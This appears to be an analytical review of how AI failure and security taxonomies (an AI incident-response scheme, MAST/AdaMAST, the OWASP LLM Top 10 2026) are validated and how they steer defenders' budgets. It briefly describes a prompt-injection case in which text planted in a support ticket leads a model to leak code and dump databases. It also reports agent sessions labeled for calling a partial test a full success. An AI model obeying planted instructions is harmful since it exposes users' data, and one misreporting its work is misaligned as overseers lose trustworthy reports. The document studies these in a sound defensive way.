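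Whether 0.47 is good enough depends on how people use the labels. If the coders make mistakes independently and equally often, 73% agreement means that each picks the correct half about 84% of the time. The split is then worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong label is more than about five times the benefit of a correct one. If both halves call for the same response, a correct label has no benefit, and the split isn't worth any loss of agreement. With ATT&CK's Stealth and Defense Impairment, a correct label can help get a disabled security tool repaired quickly, but a wrong one may leave a machine unprotected.

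### What the incident-response study tested

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tested a revised taxonomy of how companies, courts and others reportedly responded to AI incidents. They started from an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which had 23 subcategories based on published frameworks. They added four categories and nine subcategories for responses they found in news reports, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses from news articles and gave each of 6,893 incident records up to five labels.

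Two annotators then labeled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The main measure was overlap, the number of labels that both annotators chose divided by the number that either chose. If one annotator picks "investigation", "lawsuit" and "refund", and the other picks "lawsuit", "refund" and "denial", the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

| Coders | Overlap | Kappa across all subcategories | Records with identical labels |
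| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two annotators | 0.66 | 0.76 | 27% |
| The model and the first annotator | 0.76 | 0.84 | 48% |
| The model and the second annotator | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55% |

Overlap and kappa are on different scales, so comparing the overlap of 0.66 with a minimum set for kappa would be a mistake.

The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that its labels are good enough for totals over thousands of records. The result shows that the model wasn't an outlier, but all three coders could still have made the same mistake.

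The lowest kappa for any subcategory was 0.17, for Conflict of Interest Protections. This subcategory came from the original MIT taxonomy, so its low score isn't evidence against the nine new ones. The model's kappa with the second annotator was at least 0.82 on each of those. The low score also depends on very few cases. The second annotator used the label on eight of the 300 records. If the first annotator used it on three, including one of those eight, they would agree on 97% of the records and still get a kappa of 0.17. The model used the label only six times in the whole archive, so anyone counting responses in news reports could drop it without losing much.

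A bigger limitation of the test is that neither the model nor the annotators saw the subcategory definitions or the rules for borderline cases. They worked from the names alone, so the scores show that people read the names in similar ways but don't test the written rules. At least one of those rules conflicts with a worked example. The rule puts a regulator's fine under legal action and reserves the financial category for compensation, settlements and court-ordered damages, but the example gives a regulator's $10 million fine both labels. Annotators who had used the definitions would probably have noticed the conflict.

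The annotators also saw only the responses the model had extracted, so they couldn't tell what it had missed or distorted. In a separate check, another model judged 87% of 375 extracted statements faithful to the articles. None of this shows whether a company did what it announced or whether the response reduced harm.

### Cases that fit nowhere

Only 67 of the 6,893 records, about 1%, were labeled only "Other". Coders can produce a rate this low by forcing cases into categories that don't fit. In one record, a company executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you", and someone removed an engineer from the hall. The model classified this as denial, though Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that neither action was a meaningful response to an AI incident. The model had also set aside 2,803 articles before classification because it found no response in them, so any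 unfamiliar response it missed there could not be counted as "Other".

Maintainers can learn more from changes in the share of cases coded "Other" than from the share itself. If it rises for several months under the same version of the taxonomy, new kinds of cases are probably arriving. Double-coding shows how many cases a revision moves out of "Other", but someone should also read a sample of those cases to check that they fit their new categories.

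The nine new subcategories account for 37% to 42% of the labels in the study's three incident collections. Coders therefore use them, but many of those cases might have fit the old taxonomy. For example, the old entry for incident response already included emergency shutdowns, which now mostly belong under a new entry for restricting a system.

### Cases that fit several categories

A taxonomy that allows only one label per case needs a rule for cases that fit several, and this rule can affect the results more than the definitions do. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, sorted the wrong answers that 12 language models gave to math problems in 11 languages. In the main category, a model notices an important detail and then drops or misuses it. Half the failures had evidence for more than one category, so the software checked the categories in a fixed order and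 used the first match.

Changing only that order moved the main category's share of failures from 26% to 76%. The residual category stayed at 8.5%, so a maintainer watching only the residual rate would have missed the problem. Trying every order takes almost no work once the evidence for each category is recorded, and any list that assigns single labels by order should be checked this way.

A published rule is better than an accidental order, but some rules are more informative than others. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attack on a robot by the first part of the system that the attacker makes untrustworthy. If a robot's camera correctly reads a malicious sign and the robot obeys it, the attack came through the environment. If someone shines a light that corrupts the camera's image, the attack came through the sensors,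 even if the robot makes the same dangerous movement.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses a simpler rule to classify failures in a Microsoft service that runs language models. When an incident has several causes, the coder chooses the one that appears first in the written summary. Kappa was 0.89 on 31 incidents that engineers labeled twice, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. The rule is easy to follow, but it makes the label depend partly on how someone wrote the summary. Liu and colleagues' rule takes more judgment, but its labels give a defender more information.

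### When people and a model disagree

Many maintainers will use a language model as one of the coders. If the model disagrees with a person, a second person can help show whether the category is unclear or the model is applying it badly. In Beesetty's study, native speakers of each language judged the failures, and a second group of speakers judged them again. On the cases where both groups gave a clear answer, kappa was 0.66 between the two groups, but no higher than 0.10 between either group and the model.

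The category was therefore usable, and most of the trouble came from the model's instructions, which had a broader definition than the people's and no option for unclear cases. When Beesetty gave the same model the people's instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose to 0.64. Both groups had seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading, so a test with a different example would be useful.

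A study should never combine human-human and human-model agreement into one figure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports its human-model kappas, 0.72 for failures from published research and 0.81 for failures from GitHub, separately from its check of agreement between two people.

Reading the disagreements can also expose bad data. Many of the disagreements in Beesetty's study came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations left out the detail that some puppies had spots. Models that correctly solved the translated problems got answers that didn't match the answer key, and the model coder recorded this as faulty reasoning. In an incident database, a mistranslated or shortened news report could cause the same mistake.

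If the data is sound and people still disagree, the definition needs revising. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labeled 536 failures of AI agent teams. Their agreement was high (0.81) on what kind of step had failed, but only 0.37 on whether an agent was repeating itself or had stalled. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for that category. A rule like this needs to be tested on new cases by coders who didn't help write it, because the people who argued over the old cases already know the answers.

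### AdaMAST, a list that revises itself

Most of this testing is designed for categories that a maintainer writes and other people apply. A newer approach generates the categories from one system's failures. Its predecessor, MAST (2025), is a fixed list of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. Three experts who used MAST to label the same 15 records reached a kappa of 0.88, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between a model's labels and experts' labels.

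*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed list can cover in advance the failures that depend on a particular system's tools, roles and tasks. The paper's program, AdaMAST, proposes categories from step-by-step records of what an agent did. It then removes duplicates and any categories that lack evidence in the records.

Four language models then test the list of categories by labeling five records that the program set aside. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. If it fails, the program merges overlapping categories, adds missing ones, relabels those with unclear boundaries, and tries again, up to five times. It can make the same kinds of edits later, when the agent changes.

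This test is a good idea, but it is fairly easy to pass. It measures agreement about broad areas of failure, which is easier to reach than agreement about specific categories. Each round uses only five records and several attempts are allowed, so a mediocre list could pass by luck. If coverage means the share of failures that fit a category, the minimum would also allow 30% of failures to fit none. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows that people use the categories consistently, but doesn't show that the categories are correct.

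Four software experts had already labeled 117 records under a hand-made scheme with 20 categories. To check correctness, the same group of models labeled these records twice, once with AdaMAST's list and once with the hand-made one. Agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.682 for AdaMAST's list and 0.516 for the hand-made one, which is surprising because the experts had used the hand-made one themselves.

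Both figures are for three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures). Agreement with the experts on the 20 specific categories was only about 0.34. The 0.682 counts a label if any of the four models chose it. When at least two had to choose it, the figure for AdaMAST's list fell to 0.50. Of AdaMAST's 29 categories, 28 matched a hand-made category, often as a narrower version, so the program had mostly split existing categories and discovered few new kinds of failure.

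### Whether the labels help anyone fix a failure

Even if people agree on how to apply a taxonomy's labels, it is useless if nobody can act on them. Ranganathan and colleagues linked each type of failure in Microsoft's service to the measures that ended it. About 60% of the serious incidents were failures of the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts. The classification helped engineers identify specific changes, such as sending requests to machines with spare capacity. The researchers report faster recovery, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much the taxonomy contributed.

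Cemri and colleagues used comparison groups. They either gave AI agents a list of failures to check their own work against or used such a list to guide how they redesigned an agent, then measured how many tasks the agents solved.

| Task | Without a list | Fixed list (MAST) | Adaptive list | Share of the gain from the fixed list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software repair with SWE-agent, 50 tasks | 60%, with free-text reflection | 68% | 70% | 80% |
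| Software repair with Claude Code, 50 tasks run three times | 64.0%, with no added reflection | 67.3% | 70.7% | About half |
| Redesigning an agent for olympiad math, 655 problems | 87.9%, with free-text feedback | 89.5% | 91.9% | 40% |

SWE-agent solved 35 tasks with the adaptive list and 34 with the fixed list, a difference that could easily be chance. In that test, the fixed list provided most of the improvement over free text without new categories. The adaptive list had a larger lead in the other two tests. The adaptive list probably helps overall, but a team that already has a decent shared list should expect a modest improvement.

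Some of the benefit may have little to do with categories. In a small math test, Cemri and colleagues gave a program the same evidence in three forms (coded labels, a prose summary and raw excerpts), and the results differed by no more than would be expected by chance. A list's main advantage may be that people and programs can reuse it without diagnosing each failure from scratch.

The most common labels also weren't the most useful for predicting failure. In the Claude Code runs, the label for reporting a partial test as a full success appeared in 41% of sessions. Sessions with this label failed 41% of the time, compared with 34% for all sessions, so it predicted little. The label for changing too many files appeared in only 12 sessions, but 11 of them failed. A maintainer should check whether a category's cases turn out differently from the rest before keeping it because it is common.

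Using a list of categories as a compulsory checklist can make judgments less accurate. In one experiment, a model had to predict whether an agent had solved a math problem. Its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when it had to go through the categories one by one before answering. It found real flaws in the agent's work and predicted failure even when the agent had succeeded.

### Local categories and shared totals

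AdaMAST's lists for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, which is what two lists of 20 categories would have if they shared five. Such specific categories help engineers who want to fix their own system, but a regulator can't add up failures from six companies if most of the categories exist at only one of them. When Cemri and colleagues grouped the categories into general families, such as running out of memory for the conversation or repeating the same steps, the overlap rose to 0.50.

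A crosswalk can recover some of the comparison. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps a new list of failures to MAST. The list covers agents that act for different people and keep their data private from each other. Each failure is marked as shared with MAST, a sharper form of a MAST failure, changed in meaning, or new.

Only counts of failures that both lists share are reasonably safe to add together. Failures whose meanings have changed are the riskiest to combine because they look comparable. For example, withholding information from another agent is usually a failure if both agents work for the same person, but it may be correct if they work for competitors. Three MAST failures, including loss of conversation history, have no counterpart in the new list, so a count of zero for them wouldn't mean that the agents had become more reliable.

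AdaMAST keeps its top level fixed and lets everything below it change. Its three top-level groups are based on where an engineer would make the repair: the surrounding software, one agent's role, or knowledge of the subject. ATLAS has grown similarly, keeping its tactics stable while adding many techniques. A stable top level also suits what coders can do reliably. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models could sometimes identify broad categories of failure but struggled with specific ones.

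There is little evidence that the fixed groups help agents perform better. Lists with the three groups beat flat lists by 3.3 percentage points on one test and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was conclusive. The argument for the fixed groups is that they allow comparison, which works only if their meanings stay the same.

In AdaMAST, the meaning of the group for roles varies between systems. It normally covers agents with different jobs, such as a solver and a checker. For Claude Code, which works as a single agent, Cemri and colleagues used it for the planning, editing and verifying phases of work. In some other systems the group is empty. Adding up "role failures" across these systems would repeat the mistake of the dashboard that mixed two meanings of TA0005.

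The totals can also shift when the system changes. During the redesign of the math agent, the role group's share of failures rose from 40% to 47% as the agent gained more roles, but this doesn't mean that any role performed worse. To compare the finished designs, Cemri and colleagues froze the final list and applied it to all of them. The starting design had 107 labeled failures, the design guided by free text had 79, the one guided by the fixed list had 61, and the one guided by the adaptive list had 55. Applying one list to every design is the right method, although this list came from the adaptive run and may describe some designs' failures better than others'.

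A maintainer who adopts this arrangement should give the top-level groups permanent codes and definitions, and add a separate group when a system doesn't fit them. The top-level groups need their own agreement test because outsiders can combine totals only at that level. Engineers can change local categories as often as they like, as long as each stays under one group. A local category that arises independently in several systems is a good candidate for the shared list.

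## How categories direct defenders' attention

A list that everyone applies consistently can still distort what defenders worry about. In experiments, people give too little weight to problems that a list leaves out, and they give a problem more weight when it is split in two. If defenders do the same, adding, splitting or merging entries shifts some of their attention, even when the attacks haven't changed.

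### Missing branches and equal shares

A fault tree is a diagram whose branches group the ways something can fail. In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to imagine 100 occasions when a car wouldn't start and to estimate how many had each cause. One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Another saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

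The first group attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the second group never saw. The second group should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but it attributed 14% and spread the rest over the branches it saw. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

Adding detail to a branch made little difference, but presenting one branch as two raised its judged importance.

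Part of the shortfall could be sensible. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may reasonably count a corroded cable as a battery problem. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen considered this and other explanations in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), and concluded that they can't fully account for a broader bias called partition dependence. In Fox and Clemen's account, people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later paper on reducing the bias, uses a model of the same general form:

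judged share = w × (1 ÷ number of categories) + (1 − w) × share that the evidence supports

Suppose a list has four categories, and a team's evidence supports a 10% share for attacks that evade detection. If the team gives a weight of w = 0.3 to an equal split among the categories and the remaining 0.7 to its evidence, it will judge the share to be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%. The maintainer then splits the category into two equal halves, so the list has five categories. The team will now judge the share of each half to be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%, or 19% together, though it has learned nothing new about the attacks.

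Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found that the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but that it affected even leading experts in decision analysis.

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that grouping also changes how people divide money among beneficiaries. The effect was weaker in people with more relevant experience and in those with stronger preferences. None of these experiments involved planning cyber defenses, so they can't show how large the effect is there.

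Readers may be more likely to overlook missing risks in the OWASP LLM Top 10 than missing problems in the car diagram, because the OWASP list has no "all other problems" entry to remind them that something could be missing.

### Where OWASP's vote and its incidents disagreed

OWASP's 2026 ranking allows a rare comparison between expert judgment and recorded failures. Hundreds of practitioners contributed their views, as in earlier editions, but this time OWASP also used the 6,639 incidents it could classify from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. OWASP's Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the project built programs to read and sort the records.

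The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP chose those weights so that one noisy year of data couldn't outweigh the vote. If it had taken a weighted average of ranks, moving an entry from tenth to first in the incident data would have improved its average rank by only 2.25 places (9 × 0.25).

Voters ranked Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. An entry ranked ninth in the vote and first in the incident data would have a weighted average rank of 7.0, and Misinformation finished seventh.

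Prompt injection, by contrast, ranked first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Even if it ranked eleventh on incidents, its weighted average rank would be 3.5, behind Sensitive Information Disclosure's average of 2 if that category ranked second on both measures. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a large lead in the vote keep prompt injection first.

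OWASP's list has only ten entries, so for there to be an eleventh place, the classifiers must have used more categories than OWASP published. Respan reports that OWASP decided against separate entries for several risks, including instructions hidden in images or audio, which it put under Prompt Injection. If the classifiers had counted those attacks separately, prompt injection would have looked rarer than it does under the final definition.

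### Why the databases contain so few injections

OWASP's 2026 edition attributes the gap to good defenses: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This could be partly right. If a company strictly limits what its chatbot can do, an attacker may fool the model without causing any harm worth reporting.

But OWASP's own people doubt that anyone can reliably stop prompt injection. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" two months before the list came out. Wilson says attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of the 12 published defenses they tested, which also suggests that any benefit to defense comes from limiting the damage rather than blocking the injections.

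Older kinds of software flaws still appear in security databases despite good defenses. Programmers have long had a reliable fix for SQL injection, yet Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found 11 cases of it among 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language models or related software.

OWASP's explanation, as stated, is also hard to disprove, because a high count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP interprets a low count as consistent with the same rank.

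Someone labeling incidents might file an injection under whatever it led to. Shifat and colleagues had two people label a random sample of 100 advisories about software used with language models, using OWASP's 2025 entries. The labelers could give an advisory several labels and did so for 37. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 before they discussed their differences.

Prompt injection was the third most common label, in 18 advisories, behind Supply Chain (44) and Excessive Agency (20), so injection cases reach at least one public database. Of the 18, ten also had the label Improper Output Handling and ten had Excessive Agency, including seven that had both. So 13 (10 + 10 − 7) had a label for what happened after the injection. If the annotators could have used only one label and had chosen the later step, at most five advisories would have had the prompt injection label.

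OWASP's own material encourages this kind of filing. NTT Data Intellilink (2026), in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回*, quotes an OWASP example of prompt injection in which text planted in a bug tracker or support ticket leads a model to copy private code and dump databases. Someone who looks only at the outcome could easily file that under Sensitive Information Disclosure. The 2026 edition also has a diagram that arranges the ten risks in rings by their role in an attack. The outer ring holds ways in, the middle ring holds risks that make an attack worse, and the center holds the final harms, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. A typical attack passes through more than one ring, so it needs more than one label.

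It therefore matters whether OWASP's classifiers could give an incident several labels. Neither OWASP's announcement nor Wilson's account to ReversingLabs settles this. OWASP does use several labels elsewhere. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* reports that OWASP filed one of eight incidents, the breach of Mexican government agencies, under Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and an entry from its agent list.

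At least ten other categories had as many cases as prompt injection or more, so if each incident had only one label, prompt injection accounted for at most 603 of the 6,639 cases, or 9%. Its share of the GitHub sample was 18%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 27%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, although OWASP's data came from a wider range of sources.

Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that other people install. About 80% of the GitHub advisories already had a fix. If someone tricks a bank's in-house chatbot, there may be no product to list and no update to publish. Vulnerability databases also count each flaw once, however many attackers use it, whereas harm databases usually count events.

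The choice of databases matters even more for Misinformation. It didn't appear in any of the 100 GitHub advisories, so its true share there is probably below about 3%. Most of OWASP's misinformation cases presumably came from the AI-harm database. If so, Misinformation's rank depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each source, and adding another large vulnerability database could push it back down even if models misled people just as often.

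Shifat and colleagues found that advisories usually describe the flaw in the code and often leave out the model's part in the attack. Their annotators could look up what the affected software did, but a classifier that reads only the advisory might label the attack as ordinary command injection. OWASP set aside 1,075 records for lack of detail, more than the largest possible number of prompt injection cases under single labels. If those records were more likely than the rest to involve prompt injection, leaving them out would have lowered its rank.

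On this evidence, filing by consequence is probably the biggest reason for the low count, and the choice of databases also matters. The defense effect may also contribute, but OWASP has shown less evidence for it than its confident wording suggests. Prompt injection may still deserve first place because it can lead to so many other failures.

OWASP could test most of these explanations with records that it already has:

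| Explanation | Data that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Strong defenses | Companies' logs of attempted, successful and harmful injections, before and after they added defenses |
| Filing by consequence | The same incidents with separate fields for how the attacker got in and what happened next |
| Choice of databases | Separate rankings for the vulnerability databases and the harm database |
| Classifier errors | Labels by people for a random sample, including some of the records that OWASP set aside |
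| Extra categories | The full list of categories that the classifiers used, with a count for each |

Only the company logs would be hard to get. Outsiders could also start with PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset that links each incident to OWASP and ATLAS entries. They would need to hide the existing labels from their coders. Otherwise, they would mostly measure whether coders accept labels they have already seen.

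### From a category to a budget

Categories can influence spending through dashboards, audits, purchasing and tests.

A coverage dashboard shows how many of a list's entries a company's detection rules address. The usual percentage weights every entry equally, which builds the equal-share bias into the software. Suppose a company has rules for 80 of 100 techniques, and the maintainer splits one of the uncovered techniques into six. Coverage drops from 80% to 76% (80 of 105). The company can return to 80% by writing rules for four of the new entries, even if attackers rarely use them and the money would do more good elsewhere.

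Auditors and customers influence defenders more directly. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan writes that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline and that they appear in procurement questionnaires. PromptShield's *OWASP LLM Top 10 explained for application security engineers* warns that a customer's procurement reviewer will ask about the 2025 list and that an auditor will compare the engineers' safeguards with it. A supplier then needs an answer for each of the ten entries and has less reason to spend money on risks that reviewers and auditors don't ask about.

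Companies also build tests around the entries. Respan sells a tool that attacks a customer's AI agent, labels each confirmed finding with OWASP and ATLAS codes, and gives the agent a letter grade. The customer can block a software release if the grade is too low. Respan points out that anyone who can talk to the agent can test some categories, but testing for Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning requires access to the systems that build the product and supply its data. A company that tests only through conversation could get a good grade without testing for Supply Chain problems, the most common label in the GitHub sample. Respan sensibly recommends reporting both categories as untested.

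Vendors also use the categories. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, and that this "tells enterprises where to start". But Respan reports that OWASP is most confident in its ranking of Sensitive Information Disclosure. Two companies reading the same list could therefore start with different categories, perhaps depending on which vendor they heard from first.

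Budgeting by category can also underfund protections that help with several risks. Eric reviewed OWASP's recommended defenses and found that those for six of the ten entries amounted to giving the system few permissions, checking authorization outside the model, or checking its output before use. If a company gives each risk its own budget and manager, it may be unclear who is responsible for these shared measures. A budget organized by protection, with the relevant risks listed beside each one, would avoid this.

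The evidence that the list changes spending is anecdotal. Dave Hayes, whose company FusionAuth sells identity software, told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the 2026 list should spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what a fooled model can reach. This advice is useful, but it is an opinion about where money should go. None of these accounts compares budgets before and after a revision. OWASP's figure of 10,000 downloads in 48 hours shows interest in the list but doesn't show whether readers changed anything as a result.

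A maintainer could measure part of this effect before releasing a new version. Half of a group of security staff would get the old list and half would get the draft, and each person would plan how to divide 100 hours of testing the same imaginary product among the entries. If staff gave the parts of a split category many more hours in total than they gave the original category, the maintainer could check whether anything about the attacks justified the increase. The exercise would take less than a day, though people's plans may differ from what their employers pay for.

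### Teams with their own threat models

A fair objection is that good security teams set priorities from a threat model rather than a public list. A threat model describes what is worth attacking in their own system, who might attack it and how. On this view, teams use OWASP or ATT&CK codes afterwards to explain their findings to customers and colleagues, so a change in the list alters their reports without changing which threats they work on.

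The experiments partly support this, since the bias was weaker in people who knew the subject well. Some practitioners also openly disagree with OWASP's ranking rather than taking their priorities from it. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency can leave it less able to find and fix its own security gaps.

But even the mechanics and the decision analysts were affected. Experience probably helps least with new attacks, which cause most revisions, because nobody has seen them often. Expert teams also have to answer their customers' questionnaires, which leaves them less time for defense.

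A threat model written from memory can also omit whole categories of risk. Before opening the 2026 list, Eric wrote down the three risks he thought were most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. He missed supply chain attacks, poisoning, misinformation, unbounded consumption and weaknesses in document search. His three risks all concerned what happens during a single request to a model, so he overlooked attacks that corrupt the model or its data beforehand.

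One person's exercise is weak evidence, but the order Eric worked in is worth copying. A team that writes its threat model before consulting the list can see what it would have prioritized on its own, then use the list to look for threats it missed. Eric's single entry for revealing too much information matched two of OWASP's, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Hidden Context Exposure. If he had started from OWASP's list, he might have given that concern twice as much space.
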